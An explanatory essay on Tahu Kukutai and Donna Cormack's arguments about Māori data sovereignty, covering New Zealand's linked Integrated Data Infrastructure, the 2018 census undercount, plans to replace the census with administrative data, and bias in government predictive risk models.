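# Tahu Kukutai and Donna Cormack on Datafication and Māori Data Self-Determination

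## Who are Kukutai and Cormack, and what did they write about datafication?

Tahu Kukutai and Donna Cormack are Māori academics who study how the New Zealand government collects, links and uses information about Māori, the country's Indigenous people. They write about datafication, the process of turning social life, dealings and relationships into data that can be stored, linked and analysed. They argue that linked government data has given the state more power over Māori without giving Māori more say, and that Māori should have authority over data about themselves. Their best-known joint work is a short 2019 editorial in *Kōtuitui*, a New Zealand social science journal. Several later chapters develop its claims.

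Kukutai is a demographer at the University of Waikato, with a doctorate in sociology from Stanford. In *Brief of Evidence of Professor Tahu Kukutai* (2025), she told the Waitangi Tribunal, the commission that hears Māori claims against the state, that she had worked in population research for 25 years, using official datasets from New Zealand, Australia and the United States. Much of her work is about census methods and how governments classify people by ethnicity. She also co-edited a 2016 book on Indigenous data sovereignty, which Royal Society Te Apārangi credits as the first scholarly work to develop that concept (*2025 Te Rangi Hiroa Medal*, 2025).

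One of Kukutai's projects illustrates her aims. She and her relatives in Ngāti Tiipa, a hapū (one of the kin groups that make up an iwi, or tribe), set out to reconstruct the population of their ancestors from about 1750 to 1900. Using ordinary demographic methods, they gathered the scattered records, brought them home and built a genealogical database for the hapū's own use. She has also done research for central government agencies, as well as for iwi and hapū, according to *Professor Tahu Kukutai FRSNZ*, a profile by Ngā Pae o te Māramatanga, the Māori research centre she co-directs.

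Cormack, of Kāti Māmoe and Kāi Tahu, came to data through health. She is an associate professor at the University of Auckland and, according to Tōmaiora Māori Health Research Group's *Our People*, directs that group and works on racism, colonialism and other forms of oppression. Before that, at the University of Otago, she studied how agencies collect and classify ethnicity, as well as Māori access to cancer services and cancer outcomes. The way agencies classify ethnicity can distort official statistics. In *Census 2018 and Implications for Māori*, Kukutai and Cormack (2018) recall that officials for many years misclassified Māori in birth and death registrations, and so published Māori birth and death rates that were significantly too low.

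Cormack has also long studied how racism affects health. In work with Baker, Harris and other colleagues, she treats racism as an established determinant of health and an underlying cause of ethnic inequities. According to Ngā Pae o te Māramatanga, she now co-leads a programme on how institutions' commitments to equity end up being only symbolic. She and Kukutai express the same suspicion about official promises on data.

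Both women have spent their careers using the state's figures. They dispute who decides what data the state collects, what it joins together and what it does with the result, but neither objects to counting as such. In an October 2019 webinar, *Māori, Census 2018 and data sovereignty*, Kukutai (2019) called the census the most important data collection the government runs, because it feeds into electoral seats, health funding and the monitoring of Treaty obligations.

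### The form of the 2019 text

*Mana motuhake ā-raraunga* (Kukutai and Cormack, 2019) is an eight-page piece in *Kōtuitui*, which the journal labels an editorial. The argument takes up fewer than five pages, and notes, references and an appendix fill the rest. Kukutai and Cormack make an argument about existing evidence and report no new study of their own. They rely on a survey that the research company Nielsen ran for Stats NZ (the national statistics agency), on Stats NZ's own reports about the 2018 census, and on other scholars' work about research ethics and the politics of data. Most of the numbers come from Stats NZ, the agency the editorial criticises, which makes them hard to dismiss as partisan, though the interpretation is Kukutai and Cormack's own.

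In a footnote on the first page, Kukutai and Cormack disclose that they both belonged to Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network founded in 2015, and sat on the external panel reviewing the quality of the 2018 census data. Stats NZ set up the panel in August 2018, according to the agency's *Initial Report of the 2018 Census External Data Quality Panel*. Kukutai and Cormack state that the editorial's views are theirs alone. In their census paper the year before, they had disclosed more, stating that they had used nothing Stats NZ circulated to the panel but had drawn heavily on a Te Mana Raraunga statement that they had mostly written themselves.

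So they wrote as both advocates and expert reviewers. Their knowledge of the census is worth taking seriously because of the panel seat, but their overlap with the network is a reason not to treat its criticisms as independent of theirs.

### How a life becomes linked data

The editorial's main example of datafication is the Integrated Data Infrastructure (IDI). Stats NZ runs this research database, which links records about people and households from the census, surveys, government agencies and some non-governmental organisations.

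A woman leaves school at seventeen, takes a job in a supermarket and some years later has an operation. Her school reports her enrolment to the education ministry, her employer reports her pay to the tax department, and the hospital records her admission. These are administrative data, records that agencies collect while running their services. Each agency has a practical reason for keeping its own records, but nobody at the hospital needs to know how she did at school.

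Stats NZ takes copies of such records and works out which ones belong to the same person. New Zealand has no central population register and no single personal number to join them on, as Kukutai and Cormack point out in the census paper, so the agency has to match them using identifying details. For the census, it keeps people's names and addresses and uses them to connect each form to the person's earlier census forms and to other government records. It has to know who someone is to link their records, so it removes the identifying details only after the match. De-identification therefore protects people from researchers but not from the linking.

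The researcher then sees one unnamed person's schooling, wages and hospital stay in sequence, and may see much more. Cormack and Kukutai (2022), in *Indigenous Peoples, Data, and the Coloniality of Surveillance*, list child welfare, justice, corrections and police data among the sources, including the police register of gang members.

Stats NZ controls access through the "five safes": safe people, safe projects, safe settings, safe data and safe output. Roughly, it vets the researchers, requires that the project serve the public good, makes them work in a secure environment, gives them only de-identified records, and checks their results before release. Under these rules, people have studied the causes of crime and the health costs of child poverty, and built models to predict the risk of suicide and self-harm. Some of the work concerns Māori directly. Kukutai told the Tribunal that the Ministry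 for Women had commissioned an estimate of the size of the Māori women's economy from IDI data. She added that using the database takes a fair amount of statistical skill, and that few people outside government agencies and research institutions use such data.

The five safes deal mainly with the risk that someone will recognise the woman or misuse her file. They don't require anyone to ask her whether she wants to be in the database, and Cormack and Kukutai note that linkage generally goes ahead without informed consent and that people have few ways to opt out. The rules also do little about harm that can happen without identifying anyone. If researchers find that young women with her sort of history cost the health system a great deal, a ministry can change how it treats all of them without learning who she is. Cormack and Kukutai's interest in groups starts with this problem, because a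 privacy rule built around the individual can work perfectly and still leave a whole population exposed to conclusions it had no part in drawing.

### Te Tiriti and the meaning of the title

Kukutai and Cormack base their answer to that problem on the political relationship created by Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the Treaty of Waitangi. More than 500 Māori chiefs and representatives of Queen Victoria signed it in 1840, and New Zealanders now widely accept it as a constitutional document. The New Zealand state, as a party to the Treaty, is usually called "the Crown". Stats NZ is a Crown agency, and it recognises iwi as Treaty partners to whom it owes good data.

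What the chiefs agreed to is still disputed. The state acts as the country's sole source of sovereignty, but Kukutai and Cormack (2021) write in *"Pushing the space"* that Māori have always maintained that they never gave sovereignty up. The Waitangi Tribunal reached the same conclusion in a 2014 report, which does not bind the government.

Kukutai and Cormack extend this argument to data through two related Māori concepts. Tino rangatiratanga means full or absolute chiefly authority. Mana motuhake means autonomy or self-determination; *mana* is authority or power, and the lawyer Moana Jackson, whom they quote, tied it to the human desire "to be free and to make one's own decisions in one's land". English writers often translate both concepts as "self-determination", but Kukutai and Cormack agree with the legal scholar Valmaine Toki that this loses some of the meaning. Self-determination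 in international law exists under a system of state sovereignty, while tino rangatiratanga exists whether or not a state recognises it.

*Raraunga* is the Māori word for data, so "Mana motuhake ā-raraunga" means something like "self-determination in matters of data". The network's name, Te Mana Raraunga, uses the same word and means authority over data and data systems. In Kukutai and Cormack's view, Māori already have this authority, and Stats NZ needs to justify its control. If the authority were a concession by Stats NZ, the agency could limit it and later withdraw it. A reader who thinks the chiefs ceded sovereignty in 1840 will take much of what follows as a request for better policy, which Kukutai and Cormack do not intend.

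### The argument of the editorial

They begin by observing that government has built and opened up linked data faster than anyone has built ethical checks on its use. In 2019, Stats NZ's internal review of applications to use the IDI required neither an ethics committee's approval nor outside peer review. Kukutai and Cormack argue that the absence of a compulsory ethics form should prompt "more, not less, scrutiny" of consent and harm.

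Kukutai and Cormack also doubt that Stats NZ has the "social licence" it appeals to in place of individual consent. A social licence is public acceptance that lets an organisation do something without sanction. They cite the Nielsen survey on trust in the agency and the 2018 census, in which Stats NZ filled gaps with people's records from other government sources, far more often for Māori than for the population as a whole. They argue that the lack of much protest would not show acceptance, because most people probably "do not know how their data are being used".

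Kukutai and Cormack see current data practices as a continuation of how colonial governments counted, classified and monitored Indigenous peoples. They borrow the term "data colonialism" from Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who use it for a new form of colonialism that extracts data from human life.

Kukutai and Cormack need both the Treaty and their brief comparison with colonial government to show that the wrong party is in charge, and not only that the process is weak. Without these, a reader could accept everything they say about ethics review and public trust and conclude only that Stats NZ should set up an ethics committee and explain itself better. Neither reform would change who holds the power to decide.

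They offer Māori data sovereignty as the alternative. They define it as the inherent rights and interests that Māori have in the collection, ownership and use of Māori data, meaning information about or from Māori people, language, culture, resources or environments. If the woman in the example is Māori, her school and hospital records are Māori data, and they concern her people as well as her. The appendix reprints 16 principles from Te Mana Raraunga that describe what Māori data sovereignty would involve.

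Kukutai and Cormack acknowledge the "tremendous potential" of data to benefit individuals and groups, and they do not call for the IDI to close. They write largely for fellow social scientists, who use the database, and want them to hold those in power to account. Stats NZ was already revising the application process to include some Treaty considerations and *tikanga* (Māori custom and correct practice), according to a note in the editorial.

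### The joint writings in order

Kukutai and Cormack wrote the editorial early in their joint work, which shifted in focus from a technical problem with one census towards state power in general.

- 2018: in the census paper, a research note for the *New Zealand Population Review*, Kukutai and Cormack warn of a poor count of Māori before Stats NZ has released any census results.
- 2019: in the editorial, Kukutai and Cormack widen the complaint from the census to linked data and the researchers who use it.
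- 2020: "Not one byte more", a chapter with Chris Cormack, a library software developer according to The Spinoff's *Tahu Kukutai, Donna Cormack and Chris Cormack*, sets data sovereignty against data colonialism in a book on technology, ethics and policy.
- 2021: in "Pushing the space", Kukutai and Cormack ask whether government policy can deliver Indigenous data sovereignty, and answer that it cannot do so in full within a colonial settler state.
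- 2022: in the surveillance chapter, Cormack and Kukutai trace the state's monitoring of Māori from racial categories in the census to linked data and predictive models.

In 2021 they also published "Pandemic paternalism", a four-page reflection on the Covid-19 pandemic that appears in the University of Waikato's *Our Research*. Two years later, they and five others wrote the Māori Data Governance Model, a framework that government agencies could put into practice.

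## Did Stats NZ have permission to link and reuse people's data?

Stats NZ generally did not ask people before it linked their records, though Kukutai and Cormack do not claim that this broke the law. In the 2019 editorial, they consider whether independent ethics review of the research and public acceptance, which the agency calls its social licence, made up for the missing consent. They find gaps in the ethics review and doubt that the agency had public acceptance.

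### Who reviews the research

In 2019, a researcher who wanted linked records on much of the country might not have needed an ethics committee's approval, although a university researcher usually needs it to interview thirty people. Stats NZ reviewed applications to use the IDI internally, and Kukutai and Cormack found no common standard for ethics review outside the agency. The Health and Disability Ethics Committees, which exist by law to check health research, did not require approval for health projects that used IDI data. Some universities required an ethics application for existing datasets and others did not. People in government departments, think tanks and consulting companies also used the database, without internal ethics processes. Whether anyone outside Stats NZ considered a project's ethics therefore depended largely on the researcher's employer.

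Kukutai and Cormack argue that a project can raise ethical problems even when no ethics committee asks to review it, so researchers must then ask for themselves who agreed, who benefits and who could be harmed. An ordinary committee might still miss the harm to whole groups that worries Kukutai and Cormack, because it is used to protecting individual participants. Compulsory review would therefore help their cause only if reviewers looked for harm to groups as well.

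Outside oversight of Stats NZ's use of government records was still in dispute in 2026. Submitters to Parliament's Justice Committee, which was examining a bill to change the census, asked for an independent board to oversee the use of administrative data. The committee discussed the idea but recommended no amendment, according to its report in New Zealand Parliament's *Data and Statistics (Census) Amendment Bill* (2026). Stats NZ pointed instead to its data advisory groups, privacy impact assessments and published methods papers.

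### The argument about social licence

The term is most common in mining and forestry, where a company can hold every legal permit and still need the acceptance of people whose land or water it may damage. Gulliver and colleagues, whom Kukutai and Cormack cite, trace the idea to the sociologist Everett Hughes, who studied when society lets a profession break ordinary norms.

Kukutai and Cormack don't number their steps, but their argument runs roughly like this:

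1. Stats NZ depends on social licence, in place of individual consent, when it links records and lets researchers use them.
2. An organisation holds such a licence only while its conduct meets the community's expectations.
3. Most people do not know Stats NZ well, and fewer than half trust it with personal information.
4. Māori probably know it and trust it less than others do, yet it draws on their records more.
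5. People who don't know what an agency does with their data cannot accept it by staying quiet.

They conclude that the licence is "far from assured", and weakest among the people whose records Stats NZ reuses most.

The figures come from the survey Nielsen ran for Stats NZ in 2018. Of 2,000 respondents, 23% knew the agency reasonably or very well and a third viewed it positively. Nielsen put the questions about trust to the 1,938 who knew at least a little about the agency or had filled in a census in the previous five years. Among them, 47% had moderate or high trust that Stats NZ would use people's information for society's good, and 49% that it would keep the information safe. Fewer had this much trust that it would be open about how it manages the information (42%) or take account of the public's views (36%).

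These are poor numbers for an agency that relies on goodwill, but they don't show that most people distrust it. Someone who has barely heard of Stats NZ may have no opinion, and Kukutai and Cormack don't report how the remaining answers divided. Their claim that most people don't know about data linking is plausible but unproven, because none of the results they quote measures awareness of it. Someone who knows Stats NZ only for running the census might still assume that departments share records.

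The fourth step is weaker. Only 301 of the respondents were Māori, and Kukutai and Cormack write that this was too few for separate results. They rely instead on Gulliver and colleagues and on a 2017 report by the Tūhono Trust about Māori views of social licence, which they think "strongly suggests" lower knowledge and trust. The size of any gap is therefore unknown. A simple random sample of 301 has a margin of error of just under six percentage points, so Nielsen could probably have detected a large gap. The general case against the licence still holds because it rests on the national figures. But the claim that the people most exposed to data linkage trust it least needs a measured Māori figure, which the editorial doesn't provide.

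If a licence is only permission to act without sanction, as Stats NZ defines it, the lack of protest after the 2018 census counts in Stats NZ's favour. But the lack of protest is poor evidence that people accepted the use of their data, because there was so little for them to notice. The comparison with mining helps Kukutai and Cormack here, since people who live beside a mine can see it and block the road, while nobody sees a tax record joined to a hospital record.

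### The 2018 census

Stats NZ ran the 2018 census mainly online, and too many people did not take part. Kukutai and Cormack estimated in their 2018 paper that it had missed up to 30% of Māori. Stats NZ's interim figures, published the next year, supported their estimate. The agency had full individual forms from 68.2% of the Māori it should have counted, 65.1% of Pacific peoples and 83.3% of the whole population. The rates are higher if they include partial responses, for which Stats NZ had no individual form but could take at least two basic details, such as a name and date of birth, from another form. In her 2019 webinar, Kukutai compared these higher rates with those from the previous census.

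| | Māori | Pacific peoples | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, full or partial response | 89.7% | 90.8% | 93.2% |
| 2018, full or partial response | 74.3% | 73.5% | 87.5% |
| 2018, full individual form only | 68.2% | 65.1% | 83.3% |

Stats NZ looked for people missing from the census in other government datasets and added them. It also obtained lists of everyone who was in a prison or a defence establishment on census night, compared the lists with the forms, and added those who had not answered. In earlier censuses, prisoners were counted only from their own forms. People added from administrative records made up 11% of the final dataset of about 4.7 million. Kukutai and Cormack report that 23% of Māori in the dataset were added from other government data.

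The 11% and the 23% both appear to count people who entered the dataset without responding, so the comparison is fair. The 11% counts people whom Stats NZ added. Kukutai and Cormack explain the 23% as if it counted missing answers, listing places where the agency found information, such as birth registrations, tertiary enrolments and people's 2013 census forms. But they also report that 71% of Māori in the dataset came from individual forms and 6% from partial responses, which leaves 23% with no response of either kind. The comparison understates the gap between Māori and everyone else, because the 11% includes Māori.

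Missing answers are a separate and larger problem, since Stats NZ also had to find an ethnicity for people with only partial responses. According to Kukutai's slides, it took the ethnicity of 15.0% of Māori from their 2013 census forms and of another 13.1% from administrative records. The equivalent figures for Europeans were 6.8% and 3.8%. So more than half of these Māori answers were five years old, but people had given them themselves or someone in their household had.

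Stats NZ could not fix the iwi affiliation data this way. In April 2019 it announced that it could not provide official iwi statistics from the census, the only official dataset that collected affiliation reliably. Iwi use those statistics for planning and development and in Treaty settlements. Stats NZ did not publish estimated iwi counts for 2018 until 2021.

### Counting people who had not answered

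Stats NZ had strong reasons to add the records. Without them, the census would have left out roughly a quarter of Māori. The government uses census figures to set the number of Māori electorates and allocate health funding, so leaving out people who had not consented would have meant fewer seats and less money for Māori. Dividing the response rates by the shares in the dataset suggests that the finished file held about 96% of Māori and 98% of the whole population. The external data quality panel, which included Kukutai and Cormack, endorsed the methods. It found that the data on Māori descent met the accuracy requirements, but it downgraded ethnicity data from high to moderate quality and judged household and family data to be generally low quality.

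Kukutai and Cormack object less to the method's accuracy than to how little it resembled what most New Zealanders understood a census to be when they took part, or didn't. The panel approved the methods but also had concerns about social and cultural licence. Kukutai's slides also record the panel's finding that Stats NZ had failed to meet its Treaty obligations over the iwi data.

Consent is an awkward standard here because people who ignore a census form cannot easily agree to be included by other means. The traditional census never depended on consent either, since the law requires people to fill it in. But the form does give people notice. They see the questions, choose how to describe themselves and know who will hold the answers. People whom Stats NZ adds from a prison list or an enrolment record get none of this. Kukutai and Cormack's principles allow for cases where full consent is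 impractical, provided that stronger governance makes up for it, and Kukutai and Cormack ask "at the very least" for such governance over the census. This is more workable than asking everyone missing from the census for permission, and Stats NZ could have done it without leaving anyone out.

### The decision to end the five-yearly census

The 2018 repair was also a step in a longer plan. In 2012 Cabinet first considered a census based on administrative data, and Kukutai and Cormack noted in 2018 that a fully administrative census was the long-term aim. In June 2025 the Statistics Minister, Shane Reti, announced that the government would drop the traditional census. From 2030, Stats NZ would draw mainly on existing records and publish results every year. A new annual survey, starting in 2027 and growing to 60,000 households, would fill some of the gaps, as would "tailored solutions" for Māori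 and other groups that are harder to measure.

Money was a large part of the reason. The 2023 census cost about NZ$325 million over five years, and Stats NZ expected another of the same kind in 2028 to cost NZ$400 million. It has about NZ$227 million for 2024 to 2029. Sean Broughton, a general manager at the agency, gave these figures in a statement to RNZ for *Census concerns over the 'cost of getting it wrong'* (2025). He also said that response rates were falling, that annual figures would be more useful, and that administrative data already covered about half of the census variables. His examples of high-quality data included age, income, work and education, but not ethnicity or iwi affiliation.

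Stats NZ set up a Future Census Independent Evaluation Panel in 2024, which considered five options and made 83 recommendations. Accounts of its conclusions differ in emphasis. In Stats NZ's *Approach to the manner of taking the next census*, officials told the Government Statistician that the panel generally supported the shift but feared that government data systems would not be ready by 2028. The New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties' *Submission* on the 2026 bill adds that all five options assumed the shift, and that the panel recommended running the 2028 census the same way as the 2023 one. Panel member Jesse Whitehead said in Science Media Centre's *Nationwide census scrapped* that the decision did not align with the panel's views.

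These accounts are compatible, because the panel accepted the direction but thought 2028 was too soon. Waiting until 2030 gives agencies two more years to prepare, but it removes the 2028 census that would have shown how well they had done. RNZ reported that the panel did not consider the cost of its advice because Stats NZ had not asked it to.

Kukutai objected publicly, including in a 2025 piece in *Science* titled "Census in crisis—further erasure of Indigenous Peoples?" In comments to the Science Media Centre, she argued that the data on iwi affiliation would degrade quickly because Stats NZ has no other reliable source for the whole population. She did not want government agencies to fill the gap by collecting more data, because she thought they had done it badly so far and doubted that iwi would want them to. She preferred to invest in data systems that iwi run. She also expected the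 country to lose information on language, religion, household arrangements and childlessness. Broughton, by contrast, said the agency had good administrative data on the number of children people have had.

Kukutai also returned to the 2019 argument, writing that Stats NZ was again claiming a social licence to reuse personal information without informed consent, although only about a quarter of people in its own research knew the agency well. She doubted the savings too, given the likely cost of bringing agencies' old systems up to standard. The Netherlands runs a cheap "virtual" census, but it has high-quality municipal records and a public that understands how the government uses them, and it does not collect data on ethnicity. Kukutai disclosed that she had worked for Te Kāhui Raraunga, an iwi data organisation, so she has an interest in the kind of investment she recommends. Her doubts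 about the data don't depend on that interest, because people without ties to the organisation share them.

Rhema Vaithianathan, who directs a centre for social data analytics, told the Science Media Centre that about 30% of ethnicity entries are missing from police data, though she thought tax records measure income better than the census does. She suggested running a shorter census alongside administrative data for a couple of decades to find the weaknesses in that data before dropping the census. Stats NZ accepted in *Modernising the census* that administrative data does not always represent the interests of groups such as Pacific peoples well. Lilley (2026) reviewed the history and existing research in *Changing how we count* and concluded that administrative sources often reinforce inequities for Māori.

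When Stats NZ needed an ethnicity for Māori who had not answered the 2018 census, its largest single source was the previous census. If it holds no more full censuses, those answers will get older each year, and the agency will have to rely more on whatever ethnicity a school, a hospital or the police recorded.

### The 2026 bill

The Government Statistician can already choose how to take the census, but moving to annual results needs a change in the law. The government introduced the Data and Statistics (Census) Amendment Bill in March 2026. Under the bill, Stats NZ would not have to publish census results until the year beginning July 2030, and would then publish them annually. The bill would remove the offences specific to refusing the census, since most people would have no form to fill in. The Statistician would have to engage with Māori about the census at least every three years. The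 bill would not require anyone's consent to the reuse of their records.

The Justice Committee received 177 submissions and recommended by majority that the bill pass. In its report, which Parliament published with the bill, the committee acknowledged submitters' strong concern that the new model had received too little outside scrutiny. Stats NZ plans an External Methodology Advisory Panel to assess whether the data are ready. The panel will include international experts and publish its findings, but it will not reconsider the decision to change the model.

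Labour and the Greens opposed the bill. Labour wanted an independent review and a checked costing first. It noted that officials expected accuracy and coverage to fall in the early years, and it repeated submitters' worry that an undercount of Māori would become harder to see and so harder to challenge. That worry has some force, because the 2018 undercount was visible in the number of Māori who had not returned a form, and people missing from administrative records have no unreturned form to count. The Greens thought that talking to Māori every three years fell short of a partnership. They also quoted Kukutai and Cormack's network, Te Mana Raraunga, which saw possible benefits in the new model but was not ready to give up the in-person census.

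Labour's opposition was enough to stop the change. As edgelered explains in the Substack newsletter *The Numbers*, census results help to set electoral boundaries, and the Electoral Act protects some of the provisions involved, so changing them takes three-quarters of MPs or a referendum. By August the reform was on hold, according to interest.co.nz's *Government census changes on hold after Labour pulls support* (2026), and New Zealand Parliament's page on the bill shows it still waiting for a second reading. The general election that followed left the governing coalition without a simple majority, as Reuters reported in *New Zealand's ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026), so it cannot reach three-quarters without its opponents' votes.

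The old law therefore remains in force and requires a census in 2028. Stats NZ had indicated that by now it would be too late to run one in the normal way, according to a report in The Post (quoted in Farrar, 2026, *We may have a census after all*). Interest.co.nz reported that a former Government Statistician thought it was still possible if the agency managed costs "quite brutally".

The government has gone ahead with work on the records without the bill. In August 2026 it began a three-year Admin Data Improvement Plan, announced in *Cross-government plan to deliver stronger data* (New Zealand Government, 2026). Agencies will give Stats NZ more complete and timely information on where people live, what work they do and their ethnicity, whether or not Parliament ends the five-yearly census.

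## Why do they connect government data with colonialism?

Kukutai and Cormack connect government data with colonialism because colonial officials counted and classified Māori to suit the state, and because they think linked data lets today's officials do so more thoroughly. They discuss the idea for about a page in the 2019 editorial, drawing on one theory about states and another about data. The history comes mainly from their 2022 chapter on surveillance.

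### Scott on legibility

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the social scientist James Scott argued that governments simplify a society in order to manage it. He compared these simplifications to abridged maps, which show only what interests the officials who draw them. When backed by state power, such a map can also change the society it depicts. For example, a register of taxable landholders can make the people listed the legal owners, regardless of earlier local custom.

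Scott called this process making a society "legible". In a later essay, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), he listed land surveys, national censuses and uniform legal codes among its tools. He did not think governments that knew less were gentler, because officials who knew little about a district often demanded too much from it and set off revolts.

Kukutai and Cormack draw on Scott's point that official categories can miss local knowledge and harm the people they describe. For example, Kukutai told the Tribunal that few official sources in New Zealand cover Māori women's role in carrying genealogy and collective identity, apart from a Māori wellbeing survey that ran in 2013 and 2018. Scott's theory explains how official data can harm people, but because it applies to any state and any population, it doesn't explain why the harm to Māori should count as colonial.

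### Data colonialism and its critics

The link to colonialism comes from Couldry and Mejias, who argue in their 2018 article *Data Colonialism* that data, unlike oil, do not exist in nature. Someone has to appropriate them by arranging daily life so that it produces a stream of records. Couldry and Mejias compare this with how colonial powers appropriated land and resources. In *Making data colonialism liveable* (2019), they write that the methods and scale have changed, but the underlying drive is still to acquire resources that yield economic value.

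Kukutai and Cormack see the same attitude in official slogans. Stats NZ's stated vision was to "unleash the power of data to change lives", and the New Zealand Data Futures Forum wrote of "unlocking" the economic and social value of data. Both phrases imply that data is an idle resource, like a mineral deposit. Kukutai and Cormack ask who is doing the unlocking, on whom, for what purpose and according to whose values.

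These are good questions, but slogans are weak evidence of colonial thinking, since companies and governments everywhere talk about data this way. A 2016 speech by Bill English, who soon became prime minister, is more revealing. According to VINE's *Government continues work on integrated data and "social investment"* (2017), he offered the public better-targeted services "if you will let us make better use of your data". He was asking for permission, but the government would decide what counted as a better service. Kukutai objected at the time that, without Māori at the forefront, she could not know whether linking her data would benefit her, her *whānau* (extended family) or her iwi.

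Other scholars dispute the theory itself. Thatcher and colleagues, who proposed the term "data colonialism" in 2016, meant it as a metaphor and explained data extraction through capitalism. Couldry and Mejias (2022), in *The Decolonial Turn in Data and Technology Research*, reply that capitalism still accumulates wealth partly through real colonial extraction. The article *Decolonising "Data Colonialism"* objects that they treat colonialism as if it had a fixed essence and overlook its historical and material roots. Brevini, Fubara-Manuel and colleagues (2024), in *Critiques of Data Colonialism*, also disagree about how researchers should use the concept.

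The objection about history matters for Māori. When the Crown confiscated land, the owners lost it, but a patient loses only some control over how a hospital record is used when Stats NZ copies it. Couldry and Mejias's theory also covers everyone whose life produces data, including New Zealanders of European descent, so it gives Māori no distinct complaint. The editorial quotes their view that data colonialism is a new form and not a "simple continuation" of the old one, but it also argues in the same passage that current practices continue colonial ones. The second claim needs evidence about what the state did to Māori.

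### The history in the 2022 chapter

Cormack and Kukutai rely on the idea of "coloniality", meaning colonial beliefs and hierarchies that outlast formal colonial rule. They begin with the census, in which officials closely tracked the number of "half-castes", people of mixed Māori and European descent, because they saw this group's growth relative to "full-bloods" as a sign of "racial amalgamation". As late as the 1950s, census reports speculated about the Aryan and Asiatic origins of Māori. Many tribes distrusted the count and linked it with taxation, conscription and the loss of land. Those aligned with the Kīngitanga, a movement to preserve Māori autonomy over Māori land, were especially uncooperative.

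Racial categories also had legal force. When the authorities declared a Māori applicant European under section 17 of the Native Land Amendment Act, the applicant's land became European land and lost the protections for Māori land. The label "rebel" could do even more harm. The government used it to help justify invading the Waikato region and confiscating more than a million acres, with the Suppression of Rebellion Act 1863 as legal support.

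The most recent case is from October 2007, when police raided homes across the country after secretly watching people under the Terrorism Suppression Act. Of the 17 people they arrested, 12 were Māori. Police barricaded whole communities only in Te Urewera, the homeland of the Tūhoe iwi. Nobody faced charges under the Act. Cormack and Kukutai connect these raids to the earlier armed raids on the Māori settlements of Parihaka in 1881 and Maungapōhatu in 1916.

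The land law is the clearest evidence that people can lose property because of an official category. The census history shows that officials chose categories to measure assimilation, but it doesn't show that a census count itself took anyone's land. The raids show how readily the police treated a Māori community as a threat, but they involved spying on particular people, which has little in common with a database that hides names from its users.

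The history makes Māori distrust of state data reasonable, but it doesn't prove that the IDI continues colonial surveillance. People now choose their own ethnicity on a census form, and iwi themselves want the figures. Cormack and Kukutai write that the underlying racial and colonial beliefs "endure", but they offer little direct evidence of what the people who built the IDI believed. Their account of prediction is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. If police and social workers have watched Māori more closely than other people, their files will reflect that, and so will any model that analysts build from them.

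### How a model can repeat past surveillance

A predictive risk model uses past cases to find which facts about people tended to go with an outcome, then scores new people on the same facts. In child protection, the outcome is usually "substantiation", an official finding that someone abused or neglected a child. Cormack and Kukutai cite the researcher Emily Keddell, who argues that "visibility bias" affects which families people report. Poor families come to official attention more easily, and so do Māori, Pacific people and women among the poor.

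A hypothetical example shows the effect. Two groups of 1,000 families have the same amount of abuse, but agencies watch group B more closely.

| Hypothetical figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Families | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Families where abuse occurs | 50 | 50 |
| Share that agencies detect | 40% | 80% |
| Cases in the records | 20 | 40 |
| Cases that agencies miss | 30 | 10 |

A model built on these records will rate families in group B as twice as dangerous, although the true rate is 5% in both groups. Testing may not expose the mistake, because analysts usually check a model against later records from the same agencies. Leaving out group membership may not help either, since earlier police contact or years on a benefit may stand in for it. Suppose the agencies trust the model and move staff from A to B, so that they detect 30% of cases in A and 90% in B. They will then record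 15 cases in A and 45 in B, and group B will look three times as dangerous. Group A loses as well, because the agencies now miss 35 of its 50 cases.

The example assumes equal true rates, which nobody can check from the records alone. Some of a recorded gap may reflect a real difference in harm. Reimagining Social Work's *How fair is an algorithm?* argues that even if police detected all offending equally, the effects of colonisation and poverty might still raise Māori risk scores. Cormack and Kukutai's argument shows that a higher recorded rate is poor proof of higher risk, but they don't estimate how much of the gap comes from visibility.

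The government did not put the child protection models into regular use. Officials first proposed using one to offer preventive services, then trialled another at the intake office of what is now Oranga Tamariki, the children's ministry. According to Reimagining Social Work, neither was in use when Stats NZ reviewed government algorithms in 2018.

### The plan to model everyone's risk of crime

Cormack and Kukutai also write that in 2016 the Department of Corrections planned to use the IDI to build risk models for the entire population, which might later inform frontline decisions. They had reason to worry about whom the models' errors would harm, since Māori made up 52% of people in prison in 2020 and 63% of women in prison.

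The plan was real, but it belonged to the heads of several justice agencies, not to Corrections alone. Kukutai and Cormack's source is *The Investment Approach to Justice*, an article in a Corrections journal by Hughes, a Ministry of Justice adviser. He expected models to estimate how many offences each resident would commit or suffer over the rest of their life. Later, frontline tools might help a police officer decide whether to refer a teenager for support, or inform bail and parole decisions if Parliament authorised it.

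The government did build the model. The justice minister said in a speech carried by Scoop that the sector had committed $2 million to it. The Otago Daily Times reported in *Crime 'crystal ball' up and running* that PricewaterhouseCoopers developed the model, which sorted the population into groups such as "career criminals", "vulnerable children" and "not at risk". Officials worked with anonymised data and did not score named people. The Ministry of Justice reported in data.govt.nz's *Algorithm assessment agency submissions June July 2018* (2018) that it was using the model by mid-2018 to decide which groups to target with crime prevention and to support budget bids.

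According to a 2019 conference paper in *Special Topic Session (STS)*, the model was also quite simple, built to show patterns of offending without explaining their causes. The paper adds that agencies found it surprisingly hard to predict major service use even four years ahead. So by 2018 the model had not become the frontline tool that Cormack and Kukutai feared. But it still sorted people into groups they had no part in defining, which Cormack and Kukutai object to in principle.

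Corrections told the same 2018 review that its only operational algorithm was RoC*RoI, which it had used since 2001. It uses mainly criminal history, and not ethnicity, to estimate the chance that someone will be reconvicted and imprisoned within five years. The score can affect a prisoner's security classification, access to rehabilitation and parole.

Johnston's *Assessing risk of re-offending* describes how Corrections updated the tool using the histories of about 40,000 people. The old version had become inaccurate for people on community sentences. Among those scoring between 0.4 and 0.5, about half as many went to prison as the tool had predicted. Johnston explains that policing and sentencing had changed since the 1980s and 1990s, the period the original data came from. For example, when police began to target drunk drivers aggressively, a drunk driver became more likely to be convicted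 again. This supports Cormack and Kukutai's argument because the score partly predicts what police and courts will do.

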